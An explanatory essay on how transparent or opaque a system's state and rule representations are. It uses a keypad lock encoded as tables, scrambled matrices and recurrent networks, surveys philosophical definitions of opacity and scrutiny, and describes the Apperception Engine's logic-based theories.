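# Transparent and opaque representations of a system's states and transitions, and what counts as human scrutiny

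## States, transition rules and the forms they can be written in

A traffic light, a game of chess and a computer program all change in steps. Computer scientists commonly describe such a system by the state it is in at each step and the rules that determine which state comes next. When a computer learns its model of a process from data, no programmer has written down the rules, so people may not be able to read the model's states or its rules. They may also be able to read one but not the other. The field that studies these questions is called interpretability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand the inner workings of an AI model.

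### State, transition function and representation

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. A transition rule determines the next state from the present state and any input. All the rules together form the transition function, f:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), input)

Here s(t) is the state at step t. A door lock with a keypad is a small example. The right code opens the door. Three wrong codes set off an alarm. The caretaker has a key that resets the lock at any time. That makes five states and three inputs, and so fifteen rules:

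| Present state | Right code | Wrong code | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong tries | Open | One wrong try | No wrong tries |
| One wrong try | Open | Two wrong tries | No wrong tries |
| Two wrong tries | Open | Alarm | No wrong tries |
| Open | Open | Open | No wrong tries |
| Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No wrong tries |

The state includes more than a bystander can see. In the first three states, the door is shut and the siren is silent, but a wrong code has a different effect in each. The number of wrong tries is a latent state, which means an observer has to infer it because nothing on the outside of the door shows it.

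A representation is the form in which a system or a person stores states or rules. The lock's rules could be written as a table, a few sentences of English, a logical formula, program code or a list of numbers. Each form makes some facts quick to find and others slow. Anyone who knows binary notation can see at a glance that 1000000 is a power of two, but has to think for a moment when the same number is written in decimal, as 64. A reader of the lock's table can find the next state in one look, but has to trace several entries to learn that nobody can get from the alarm to an open door without the caretaker's key.

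### The same lock in numbers

The lock is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a fixed list of inputs. There is a standard recipe for turning such a machine into arithmetic, and *Semidirect Fourier Delta Attention* (2026) sets it out. Number the states from 1 to 5 in the order of the table. Store the present state as a vector, a list of five numbers, with a 1 in the position of that state and 0 everywhere else. "Two wrong tries" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). This is a one-hot vector. Then make one matrix, or grid of numbers, for each input. Columns stand for the present state and rows for the next one. The matrix for a wrong code is:

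```
0 0 0 0 0
1 0 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 0
0 0 1 0 1
```

Multiplying this matrix by the vector for the present state gives the vector for the next state. The third column has its 1 in the fifth row, so a wrong code after two wrong tries leads to the alarm. In the matrix for a reset, all five 1s are in the top row. Placed side by side, the three matrices form a single weight matrix of 75 numbers, of which fifteen are 1s, one for each entry in the rule table. After any sequence of inputs, however long, the vector is still the one-hot code of the automaton's current state.

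A reader who knows the order of the states can still read this without much trouble. But nothing forces the lock's maker to use one-hot vectors. Suppose the five states have these codes instead:

| State | Code |
|---|---|
| No wrong tries | (2, −1, 2, 1, −1) |
| One wrong try | (2, −1, 4, 2, −2) |
| Two wrong tries | (1, −1, 3, 1, −1) |
| Open | (1, −1, 2, 2, −1) |
| Alarm | (2, −2, 4, 2, −1) |

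The matrix for a wrong code is then:

```
-2  -7  -2  -3  -6
 2   5   1   2   4
-3 -11  -3  -5 -10
-3  -9  -3  -3  -8
 1   5   2   2   5
```

Anyone with a pencil can check that it works. Multiplying it by the code for no wrong tries gives the code for one wrong try, and so on up to the alarm, while the codes for "open" and "alarm" come out unchanged. The method behind it is general. Take any invertible matrix M, meaning one whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, can undo. Store Ms in place of each state vector s, and MPM⁻¹ in place of each transition matrix P. Then

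(MPM⁻¹)(Ms) = M(Ps)

so each step lands on the new code for the correct next state. The bolt and the siren need adjusting too. If a to e are the five numbers in the code, the bolt draws back when −a − 2b − c − 2e equals 1, and the siren sounds when a + 2b + c + d + 3e equals 1. In every other state the sum is 0.

A person at the keypad could not tell which version was inside the door, and the two versions match in more than outward behaviour. Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, distinguish two senses in which language models (models that assign probabilities to strings of text) can be equivalent. Weakly equivalent models give every string the same probability. Strongly equivalent models also go through matching steps to produce it. By analogy, the table and the scrambled matrices are strongly equivalent, because each state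 in the table has one encoding and each move has one multiplication. However, a locksmith can see that the third wrong code sets off the alarm by reading the table, but not by reading the scrambled matrices.

So transparency does not belong to the behaviour, and it does not belong to the abstract machine either. It belongs to a representation and its reader together. A representation is transparent to readers who can know from it the elements they need to explain what the system does, and opaque to readers who cannot. With a copy of M and some matrix algebra, the locksmith could read the scrambled version after all. (Philosophers have worked this dependence on the reader into exact definitions of opacity.)

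### Neural networks, activations, weights and tokens

A neural network is a model made of simple connected units, called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the model's outputs. An activation is the number a neuron produces for a particular input, so it can change with each input even though the weights stay fixed after training. A token is a unit of text that a language model takes in or produces, typically a word or part of a word.

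These terms apply directly to the lock. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) treats an automaton's inputs as a set of tokens, each causing a transition. An RNN, or recurrent neural network, processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of activations from each step to the next. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) defines an RNN as a function from a state vector and an input vector to the next state vector. This is the formula s(t+1) = f(s(t), input) again, with the activations as the state and the transition function f stored in the weights.

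Svete and Cotterell write out the update for a simple recurrent network:

h(t) = σ(U h(t−1) + V r(y(t)) + b)

The vector h holds the activations, r(y(t)) is the current input as a vector, U and V are weight matrices, b is another list of learned numbers, and σ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. A 1954 construction by Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, turns any finite automaton into a network of this form. It uses one neuron for each pair of a state and the input that led to it, so the lock needs fifteen neurons.

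Suppose the lock is at two wrong tries and someone enters another wrong code. U adds 1 to the totals of the three neurons for what could follow from the present state: open after a right code, alarm after a wrong code, and no wrong tries after a reset. V adds 1 to the totals of the four neurons for states that a wrong code can lead to from any state. Only "alarm after a wrong code" receives both signals. If b subtracts 1 from every total and σ turns positive totals into 1 and all others into 0, only that neuron turns on. The network uses 285 numbers in U, V and b to represent the same rules as fifteen table entries.

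*Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines* (2025) similarly shows that a two-layer network without recurrence can compute the transition function of any finite automaton. Both results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't imply that training will produce weights as tidy as Minsky's, where a person assigned each neuron a meaning in advance.

### Why having every number is not the same as reading it

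Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and record every activation while running it on their own computer, so in that sense nothing is secret. But people specify how models learn and not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Source code is different, because a programmer writes it in a language meant for human readers. Someone who has only a network's weights is like the locksmith with the scrambled matrix, except that nobody ever had a copy of M.

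Examining single numbers more closely does not help, because the entry −11 in the scrambled matrix depends on the choice of M as much as on the lock. Real networks can be rewritten in fewer ways, since σ acts on each neuron separately and most ways of mixing the neurons would change the results. Reordering the neurons does not change the results, though, so a neuron's position does not indicate its meaning.

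Researchers can also watch one neuron at a time to see what makes it respond. Barez and colleagues describe an easy case, in which a neuron's activation is high whenever the current token is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing the activation by hand shifts the output towards or away from blue things. But many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. The scrambled lock has a mild version of this problem. The first number in its code is 2 for no wrong tries, one wrong try and the alarm, and 1 for two wrong tries and the open door, a grouping that has no ordinary name. The five numbers together identify the state, but no single number does. Barez and colleagues add that networks may also use concepts for which people have no natural description, so even a perfect decoding might not produce something a reader could name.

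A complete rule table can also be too large to be useful to a human reader, even if every state has a plain English name. Svete and Cotterell point out that a network with D neurons, each either 0 or 1, has 2^D possible states. With 100 neurons, that is more than 10^30 states.

Instead of reading a system's states or rules, one can treat it as a black box and study pairs of inputs and outputs from a finite test set. This works well for the lock if the tester knows there are five states and can reach each of them, since fifteen trials are then enough. But a tester who never enters three wrong codes in a row will not discover the alarm, which a person with the table can find in the third row. For a large network, any test set covers a tiny fraction of the possible cases, which is much of the reason for wanting to read the states or rules.

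### Four combinations of readable and unreadable

A model's states can take a different form from its rules. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a program that builds theories in logic from sensor readings, sorts learned models into three kinds according to these forms. In the first, vectors represent the states and arrays of weights represent the rules, and it is hard to understand what the system has learned. In the second, the states are symbolic but the rules are in the weights of a neural network, so a person has some idea which state the model is in but no idea why it moves to the next. In the third, both are symbolic. A state is a set of simple facts, and the rules are general statements such as "if X is on now, X will be off at the next step".

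They do not list a fourth possibility, in which a person can follow the rules but cannot interpret the states. The lock can be represented in all four forms.

| States | Rules | The lock in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | The rule table, with its named states |
| Readable | Unreadable | A display that reads "two wrong tries", and a trained network that computes the next display |
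| Unreadable | Unreadable | The scrambled codes and matrices |
| Unreadable | Readable | The rule table with arbitrary labels for the states: "on a wrong code, K3 goes to K5" |

The last row matters more in larger systems. With five states, a patient reader could work out from the siren that K5 is the alarm and then reason backwards to K3 in a minute. If a system has thousands of states and few of them have any visible effect, the reader can follow every rule and still not know what the rules are about.

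Fully symbolic models can have the same problem. Evans and colleagues concede that logic programs become less readable as they grow and as the learning system invents auxiliary predicates, new terms that no person chose. They maintain, as they had in *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), that even a large program of this kind is easier to understand than a large array of numbers. This is plausible, but an array of numbers is a very low standard for comparison. A reader who can parse a rule about an invented term still has to find out what the term stands for.

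## How transparency, opacity and scrutiny are defined

Philosophers of science speak of epistemic opacity ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge) when a reader lacks the knowledge to explain what a program does. The definition they cite most often comes from a 2009 discussion of computer simulations by Paul Humphreys, and Greif quotes the definition in full in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know every epistemically relevant element of it. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible.

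### Who lacks the knowledge

Under this definition, opacity depends on the time as well as the reader. The scrambled matrices are opaque to the locksmith on Monday, but if she finds a copy of M on Tuesday and does some algebra, they are no longer opaque to her on Wednesday. Greif adds that two people may differ in what they count as relevant as well as in what they know, and that they often have no common standard for settling the difference. Humphreys also applied the definition beyond people, and thought that some computer-based science might be accessible to AI systems but not to humans.

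Essential opacity can't mean that scrutiny is logically impossible, because there is no contradiction in the idea of a person checking a quadrillion steps by hand. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take the limits to be finite time, space and mental capacity. As Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, better tools let people do more within the same limits, so essential opacity is less permanent than it sounds. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, similarly distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. But they count a system as opaque in principle even when the obstacle is mathematics that nobody knows yet, which seems to be a case of opacity in practice.

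Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, argue that a definition of opacity based only on the reader is incomplete. They consider a deep neural network objectively more opaque than a set of rules that a programmer wrote by hand, even though both may baffle a layperson. Whether the opacity comes from the reader or the system affects what one should do about it. For example, a bank with a door lock controlled by a neural network could train its locksmith in matrix algebra, or it could buy a lock that runs from a rule table.

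### What there is to know

Humphreys did not explain what an "epistemically relevant element" is. Zednik proposes that an element can be a step in turning inputs into outputs, or a single state-transition. It is relevant if a person can cite it to explain another element or the final output. If someone asks why the siren went off, the move from two wrong tries to the alarm is relevant. The −11 in the scrambled matrix is part of the same event, but few people could explain anything by citing it.

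Zednik's main example is a system for judging loan applicants. It has learned from the records of earlier customers to turn an applicant's income, date of birth and home address into a risk score. Several kinds of people deal with the system, and each needs to know different things about it. Zednik sorts these needs by four questions, adapted from the levels at which the vision scientist David Marr explained how brains process information.

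| Question | What an answer provides | Who mostly asks | In the loan system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | The output for each combination of inputs | Tellers who enter the data | Dates go in as YYYYMMDD, and the risk value goes to the back office |
| Why does it do that? | The features of the world behind the inputs and outputs, and the pattern that links them | Loan officers, applicants, regulators | 0.794 means a fairly high risk; a foreign place of birth may or may not raise it |
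| How does it do it? | The states and transitions between input and output | Developers | A learned category, roughly "foolhardy", may include a past victim of a Ponzi scheme |
| Where does it do it? | The physical parts that carry out the steps | Hardware engineers, sometimes applicants and regulators | Servers in a particular country hold the data |

A story that Zednik calls probably apocryphal illustrates the difference between "what" and "why". A network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. It sorted the photographs correctly, but by the weather, because the friendly tanks were all photographed on a sunny day.

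Zednik observes that a person who asks why a system does something is asking about its environment rather than its inner workings. So on his account, a teller and an applicant can both find the loan system transparent without seeing any of its workings. Scrutiny of the system's states and rules starts with asking how it does what it does. Zednik assigns that question to developers, which may be too narrow. Suppose the system never receives an applicant's place of birth but has learned a category that serves as a proxy for it. A regulator who suspects discrimination would also have good reason to examine the learned categories.

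Researchers can sometimes answer a "how" question without examining a network's weights. Zednik describes an experiment by Hupkes and colleagues on networks that work out nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One method is to finish each bracket before going on, and another is to work from left to right, flipping signs as needed. Once the network has read the 3, the first method gives an intermediate result of −1 and the second gives 6. Hupkes and colleagues fed the network's activations to small secondary networks, a kind of probe, and compared their outputs with both predictions. The outputs fitted the left-to-right method better. Zednik cautions that nobody could see how to use these probes to change the network's behaviour. The probes give more evidence about what information is present at each step than about what the network does with it.

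### Dividing transparency by task and by level

Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist, proposed in 2016 to define transparency by what a person can do with a model. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, quotes his definitions. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency is about the learning procedure, so a network can have it while the rules it has learned remain unreadable. (Google DeepMind has since used "algorithmic transparency" in another sense, next to "variable transparency", in tests that treat a model's process and its states separately.)

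The scrambled lock is simulatable, since each step takes only 25 multiplications and some additions. But it is not decomposable, because no single number in it has an intuitive explanation. So a person may be able to carry out every step of a calculation without knowing what it represents.

Creel objects that following one input to one output is too weak a test for a whole model. A vast program may contain one short path, such as a bad input that leads straight to an error message, and being able to trace that path hardly makes the program transparent. Requiring a person to trace every path is impractical, because the possible inputs are unlimited and she would need a map of the program to know that she had covered all the paths. Creel concludes that the knowledge worth having is knowledge of how the parts relate to each other.

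She divides transparency into three forms:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm. For the lock, this is knowledge of the fifteen rules.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm, for instance how the matrices produce those fifteen moves.
- Run transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including the hardware and the data. If a power surge resets the count of wrong tries one night, no amount of study of the rules or the matrices will reveal it.

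Creel's own example of a hardware fault is a balloon-borne telescope whose data is corrupted when cosmic rays flip bits. She holds that a person can have any of the three forms of transparency without the others. In climate models, the code diverges from the algorithm as programmers add local fixes, called kludges, that make the program run but have no basis in the theory. The model may still seem to have a tidy algorithm, although the kludges may have changed it. With a small neural network, a person can trace each neuron's response to an image and predict the classification, so in a sense they know how the code works. But they still can't tell why the classification was correct or how much each neuron contributed, which Creel counts as a lack of functional transparency.

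Functional transparency is mostly about rules. Run transparency covers the states that the system actually went through and anything else that happened in the machine at the time, so these forms don't match the distinction between states and rules.

### What "explicit" means

Writers on transparency often ask for explicit rules and treat it as obvious when a rule is explicit. In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, collects some examples. Margaret Boden wanted programs that are "intelligible and explicit", with nothing important hidden in the code. Julia Galliers praised theories in logic because their axioms are open to examination, but she found that in ordinary computer code the properties of interest are often implicit in the whole system, and nobody can study the effect of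 one of them on its own.

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that ordinary intuitions about the word "explicit" are confused and even inconsistent, and proposed a criterion of constant-time processing instead. Roughly, information is explicit if retrieving it takes a fixed time, however much else is stored. An entry in an indexed table is explicit, because one can go straight to the right row and column whether there are five rows or five thousand. The same table does not explicitly represent the fact that nobody can get from the alarm to an open door without the caretaker's key, because tracing the paths takes longer as the table grows. The scrambled codes are not explicit either, since even with M⁻¹, a full decoding takes 25 multiplications for five states and 10,000 for a hundred.

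A critic later replied that Kirsh had not shown ordinary usage to be seriously confused. The critic may be right. Ordinary usage is clear enough for the rule table, and for the matrices when the locksmith has never heard of M, but it is less clear when the locksmith has M and a calculator.

Kirsh's criterion gives different results for different readers, because what one reader does in a single step may take another a long derivation, as with 1000000 in binary. Explicitness is therefore not a property of the representation itself, but the word is still useful. Handwriting is legible to some people and not to others, yet whether a given pharmacist can read a given prescription is a matter of fact. Similarly, when we call a representation explicit, we have to specify to whom it is explicit and what they use to read it.

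Information can also affect what a program does without being written anywhere in it. *Inexplicit information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses several ways this happens. The usual example, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a chess program that someone describes as thinking it should get its queen out early, although no line of the program mentions such a goal. A reader who found no such goal among the explicit rules would be wrong to conclude that the program has no tendency to move its queen early.

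*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes a later account by Humphreys that may be the most useful one for learned models. In this account, a representation is implicit if a reader needs inferences or transformations to identify what it refers to. The scrambled lock and deep networks are both implicit by this standard, and for deep networks often nobody knows the right transformation.

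Cognitive psychologists use "explicit" differently. They call knowledge explicit if the person who has it can put it into words (Kirsh, 2009, *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*). A rule can be explicit in the other sense even if the machine that runs on it can't put anything into words.

### Five tests of scrutiny

None of these authors defines human scrutiny. Ratti comes fairly close with two conditions for what he calls epistemic control, which he illustrates with the polymerase chain reaction, a standard method of copying DNA. The tracking condition is that each step conforms to biologists' current standards. The tracing condition is that some biologists can tell, in terms their field accepts, how the final result came about. Ratti treats control as a matter of degree, and says more of it makes scrutiny easier without guaranteeing a good result. But he doesn't say what a person has to do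 with a representation to scrutinise it. The other definitions contain most of the requirements, and five tests can be put together from them.

A person first needs access. Durán and Formanek analyse "knowing the elements" as having access to the steps of a process and being able to survey them. Read literally, their final definition makes a process opaque only to someone who lacks both abilities, but their discussion suggests that lacking either is enough. Access can fail because a computer generates and discards steps faster than anyone can record them. It can also fail for social reasons, such as a company's wish to keep its methods secret, which Mann and colleagues list among their eight sources of opacity.

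The person must also know what the symbols mean. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, notes that nobody can say directly how a trained network's hidden units relate to the things it models, whereas nearly every variable in a linear regression stands for something measured. Mann and colleagues distinguish two ways meaning can be missing. A network may represent a familiar concept, such as "tree", in an unfamiliar form, in which case the reader needs a translation. Or it may respond to patterns that mean nothing to people, in which case the reader would need new concepts. The scrambled lock illustrates only the first case.

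The third requirement is surveyability, which Durán and Formanek borrow from the philosophy of mathematics. There, a proof is surveyable if it has finite length and someone can check it in finite time. Taken literally, this is much too broad, since every computation that halts would qualify. They add that the exact limits depend on the reader. Lipton's "reasonable time" is closer to what an inspector would need.

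Faithfulness matters whenever a person reads a description of a system rather than what actually runs. Zednik discusses methods that approximate a complicated model near one input with a few simple rules. The rules cover a limited range of inputs and may misrepresent the model even there. Program code can also mislead. In the forum discussion of Muehlhauser's article, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, one commenter describes a function named for its original job. Programmers later gave it two more jobs, at which it fails 0.01% of the time, and reviewers who trust the name never think to test for this. The commenter would rather have reviewers who can't see the source code at all. That seems an overreaction, but readers do have to check names, since they are claims about the program.

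The last test is whether the person could find an error by reading. Creel considers the ability to find errors one of the main reasons to want transparency. She describes a programmer who gives a ready-made Python integration function a kind of data that it doesn't handle as the programmer expects. The function returns a number without a warning, and the error is hard to find in the programmer's own code because she misunderstood code that somebody else wrote.

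The door lock shows how these tests can give different answers. Suppose its maker makes one mistake, so that a third wrong code leads back to "no wrong tries" and the alarm never sounds. In the rule table this changes one entry. In the scrambled version, the matrix for a wrong code becomes:

```
-2  -7  -2  -3  -6
 0   1   0   0   0
 1  -3  -1  -1  -2
-1  -5  -2  -1  -4
 1   5   2   2   5
```

Fifteen of the 25 numbers are different from those in the correct matrix, and nothing about them looks wrong. If anything the matrix is tidier than before. Now suppose also that the correct rule table is still taped to the inside of the door, left over from before the mistake. That gives four things a person might read:

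| Test | Table the faulty lock runs from | Scrambled matrices, without M | Table with labels K1 to K5 | Old table taped to the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known meaning | Yes | No | Inputs only | Yes |
| Surveyable | Yes, 15 entries | Yes, 75 numbers | Yes, 15 entries | Yes, 15 entries |
| Faithful | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reader can find the error | Yes, in the third row | Only by calculation | Perhaps | No |

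The old table is the most dangerous of the four. It's the easiest to read, and it assures the reader that the alarm works.

The arbitrary labels get a "perhaps" because the siren, which would identify K5 in the correct lock, never sounds in this one. A careful reader might still notice that no rule leads into K5 from any other state, which is odd enough to look into. A reader who knows linear algebra can also find the error from the scrambled matrix. Its cube is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so three wrong codes in a row always return the lock to the state it started in, and guessing never sets off the alarm. She can find this without M and without knowing what any of the codes mean, but she has to think of trying the derivation. Whether people do find errors in models they can read is a question for experiments on human readers.

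### A hundred thousand rules

Whether the lock passes these tests has little to do with its size. Most systems that people want to inspect are much larger, and Muehlhauser asks how transparency changes as systems grow. He suggests that a logical system with 200 rules may be more transparent than a Bayes net with 200 nodes, but he is less sure that this holds for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes.

A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows show which ones depend directly on which others, and each variable has a table of probabilities. People usually choose meaningful variables. Muehlhauser's reason for doubt is that one can at least query the net about what it "believes" on some topic X, which may not be possible with the rules. One commenter in the forum discussion objected that this assumes the net has a node for exactly what we mean by X and that we know which node it is, whereas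 with rules one can define X and ask what follows about it. Another replied that a Bayes net can answer many questions that don't correspond to any single node, such as the probability of one thing given another. Both points seem right, but neither helps someone who wants to read the whole net. Muehlhauser remarks that a Bayes net with hundreds of nodes and no human concepts attached to them need not be more transparent than a large neural network.

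A person may be able to read every rule in a large system but not check how the rules affect each other. At ten seconds a rule, reading 100,000 rules would take about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. Those rules form about five billion pairs, which at ten seconds each would take nearly 1,600 years to check without a break. Problems may also come from three rules together. Creel makes a similar point about proofs in which a computer checks thousands of cases. Each step may be transparent, but the whole proof may still take longer than a human lifetime to check.

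A system written in logic can still be too large or complex to survey. Wood and Rebera call symbolic systems "generally transparent" and allow that small learned models may be transparent too, because of their limited size and complexity. By the same reasoning, a symbolic system should become opaque if it is large enough. Mann and colleagues accept this, pointing out that nobody can take in a program of hundreds of lines at once and that a decision tree can have too many nodes to follow.

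The best answer to the scale objection is that people don't have to do all the reading themselves. Another forum commenter gives the example of quicksort, a common method for sorting lists. Tests on 1,000 large random lists will show that it is fast, but it is very slow on a few rare inputs, and an attacker who has studied the program can construct one. Someone who can see the structure can prove facts about every input, including those no tester thought of, and software can do much of the proving. For a table of 100,000 rows, a short program could prove the kind of fact found in the lock example, that the faulty lock never reaches its alarm.

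This works only if the rules are in a form the software can reason about, which is an advantage of logic and code over most networks. The human now scrutinises a statement of what the software has proved, and trusts the software for the rest. The proofs cover only the properties someone thought to ask about, such as whether the alarm is reachable. John Fox, whom Muehlhauser quotes, warned that such guarantees are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate hazards.

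### Trust without reading

Durán and Formanek argue that a scientist can be justified in believing the result of a simulation without being able to follow it. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely than a lucky cup from a bad machine does, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. On their view, researchers are likewise justified in believing what a simulation tells them if it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

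The evidence of reliability has to come from outside the simulation, and Durán and Formanek name four sources. The first is verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which compares several different models to see whether they agree. Their example is two simulations of an epidemic in Italy that start from the same conditions, one representing individual people and the other representing populations and the movement between them. The other two sources are the record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts, which they consider rather weak on its own.

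A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is only as reliable as its random number generator, and whatever people use to check the generator needs checking too. Durán and Formanek require reasons for trusting each link in this chain, but they admit that their position has a gap because they can't tell where the chain ends.

Ten thousand correct openings are good evidence that the door will open to the right code tomorrow, but the faulty lock and the correct one have identical records if nobody ever entered three wrong codes in a row. A reliabilist can reply that the record supports trust only in situations like the ones it covers. But someone then has to decide which situations are alike, and reading the lock's rules is often the best way to do that.

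Creel gives a more general reply, though she directs it at Humphreys and two philosophers of climate modelling, Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, not at Durán and Formanek. She agrees that a system's record matters, but argues that explaining how something works requires knowing its parts and their relations, which inputs and outputs alone don't supply. She adds that scientists often can't work out the right answer without the system, so they have to look inside it to find results that its designers did not intend.

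On finding errors, one of her own examples partly supports the other side. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, ran the same calculation in two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, and got different results. The comparison uncovered previously unknown coding errors in software that many people could have read. Durán and Formanek recommend this kind of reliability check. Reading still mattered afterwards, because the scientists had to examine details such as the accuracy of the integration before the two packages agreed.

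Ratti thinks that whether opacity matters depends on what people want from a model. In cancer genomics, biologists who want to explain a tumour have to match the parts of the model to genes and processes, and see how these are organised. He considers this impossible with the large models that perform best. Biologists who only want to sort tumours into types can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measures, and he finds that opacity does them no harm. But he also describes networks that classify medical images as cancer or non-cancer using non-medical information left in the image. Comparing their results with clinical measures would not reveal this if the test images contained the same information.

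## The Apperception Engine, with states and rules written in logic

The Apperception Engine is a program that takes a sequence of sensor readings and produces a theory in logic to explain them. Richard Evans and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind and Imperial College London, described it in 2019 and tested it more widely in 2020. They use "apperception" to mean assimilating sensory information into a coherent whole. In the original engine, the states and rules are both written in logic and the model has no weights, so any trouble a reader has with it must come from something other than a numerical form.

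### What a theory contains

*Making sense of sensory input* uses a small example with two sensors, a and b, each of which is on or off at every step. Some readings are missing:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

The engine looks for a theory with four parts. The type signature lists the kinds of object, the objects themselves and the predicates, which are the properties and relations objects can have. The initial conditions are facts that hold at step 1. The rules determine which facts follow from which, and the constraints exclude some combinations of facts.

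A ground atom is a fact about particular objects, such as on(a), and a state is a set of ground atoms. Rules contain variables instead of names, so no rule can apply to sensor a alone. A static rule, which we can write with →, adds a fact to the present step. A causal rule, written with ⇒, adds a fact to the next step. The frame axiom covers everything the rules leave out: a fact stays true until an incompatible fact replaces it, and the constraints determine which facts are incompatible. Here is one theory that fits the readings:

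```
Initial conditions:  p2(a), p1(b), r(a,b), r(b,a)

Causal rules:  p1(X) ⇒ p2(X)   p2(X) ⇒ p3(X)   p3(X) ⇒ p1(X)
Static rules:  p1(X) → on(X)   p2(X) → on(X)   p3(X) → off(X)

Constraints:   each sensor is exactly one of on, off
               each sensor is exactly one of p1, p2, p3
               each sensor has relation r to exactly one sensor
```

The predicates p1, p2 and p3 are latent states, since no sensor reports them. At step 1, a is p2 and b is p1, so the static rules make both sensors on. The causal rules then make a p3 and b p2 at step 2. The old fact p2(a) lapses because a sensor can't be p2 and p3 together. Nothing conflicts with the two r facts, so the frame axiom carries them forward. Finally, the static rules turn a off and keep b on. The next steps work the same way:

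| Step | Rule applied to a | Rule applied to b | State of a | State of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (initial) | (initial) | p2, on | p1, on |
| 2 | p2 ⇒ p3 | p1 ⇒ p2 | p3, off | p2, on |
| 3 | p3 ⇒ p1 | p2 ⇒ p3 | p1, on | p3, off |
| 4 | p1 ⇒ p2 | p3 ⇒ p1 | p2, on | p1, on |

Step 4 repeats step 1, so the sensors go through the same three states forever. This sequence is the theory's trace. It matches every recorded reading and supplies the missing ones: a was off at step 5, b was off at step 9, and both were on at steps 1 and 10.

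Every theory in this language has a trace that eventually repeats, because there are finitely many facts and each state depends only on the one before. Software can therefore determine whether a given fact ever comes true by running the theory until a state repeats.

### Choosing between readable theories

Many other theories fit the same readings. One has an unseen third sensor, c, and arranges the three in a ring where each copies its neighbour's last value. It needs only two rules:

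```
r(X,Y) ∧ on(X) ⇒ on(Y)
r(X,Y) ∧ off(X) ⇒ off(Y)
```

In another theory, the sensors move between black and white cells. All three theories give the same readings for a and b at every step, however long the sequence runs.

The engine selects the theory with the lowest total of initial facts and atoms in the rules. The three-state cycle has four initial facts and six rules of two atoms each, for a total of 4 + 12 = 16. The ring has six initial facts and two rules of three atoms each, for a total of 6 + 6 = 12. The theory with moving sensors totals 17. The engine therefore selects the ring, but the ring's lower total is hardly evidence that a third sensor exists. A person could understand the engine's model completely and still be wrong about what is producing the readings.

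A short theory does not guarantee clear concepts either. The first theory the engine found for this example uses two invented predicates instead of three. A sensor is p2 in its first step on, and p1 in both its second step on and the step when it is off. So p1 has no ordinary name, like the first number in the scrambled lock's code.

Without a preference for small theories, the engine could simply record the data. *Making sense of sensory input* proves that some theory always fits by constructing one with a new predicate for every sensor at every step. For one sensor that alternates between on and off for seven steps, this theory needs thirteen rules, with six to move from p1 to p7 and seven to give the reading at each step. Its total size is 28. Two rules, on(X) ⇒ off(X) and off(X) ⇒ on(X), give the same seven readings with a total size of 5. The longer theory also predicts that the sensor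 stays on forever after step 7, since no rule leads out of p7. Anyone can read all thirteen rules, but they contain no regularity, and the paper calls such a theory "degenerate and unilluminating".

### Unity conditions and the search

A theory must also meet four unity conditions, which Evans and colleagues base on Immanuel Kant's account of how perceptions belong together. Spatial unity requires a chain of relations between every pair of objects at every step. In the three-state cycle, r appears in none of the rules and serves only to meet this condition. Conceptual unity requires every predicate to appear in a constraint, either as one of several exclusive alternatives or as a relation that each object has to exactly one other. Static unity requires every state to satisfy the constraints and the static rules. Temporal unity requires causal rules to connect each state to the next, which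 is true of every trace by definition.

Conceptual unity matters because, under the frame axiom, a fact stays true until something conflicts with it. If "on" and "off" were compatible, a theory could make both true of every sensor forever, and this would cover any sequence of readings. So people have to supply some constraints with the data, such as that a sensor is either on or off.

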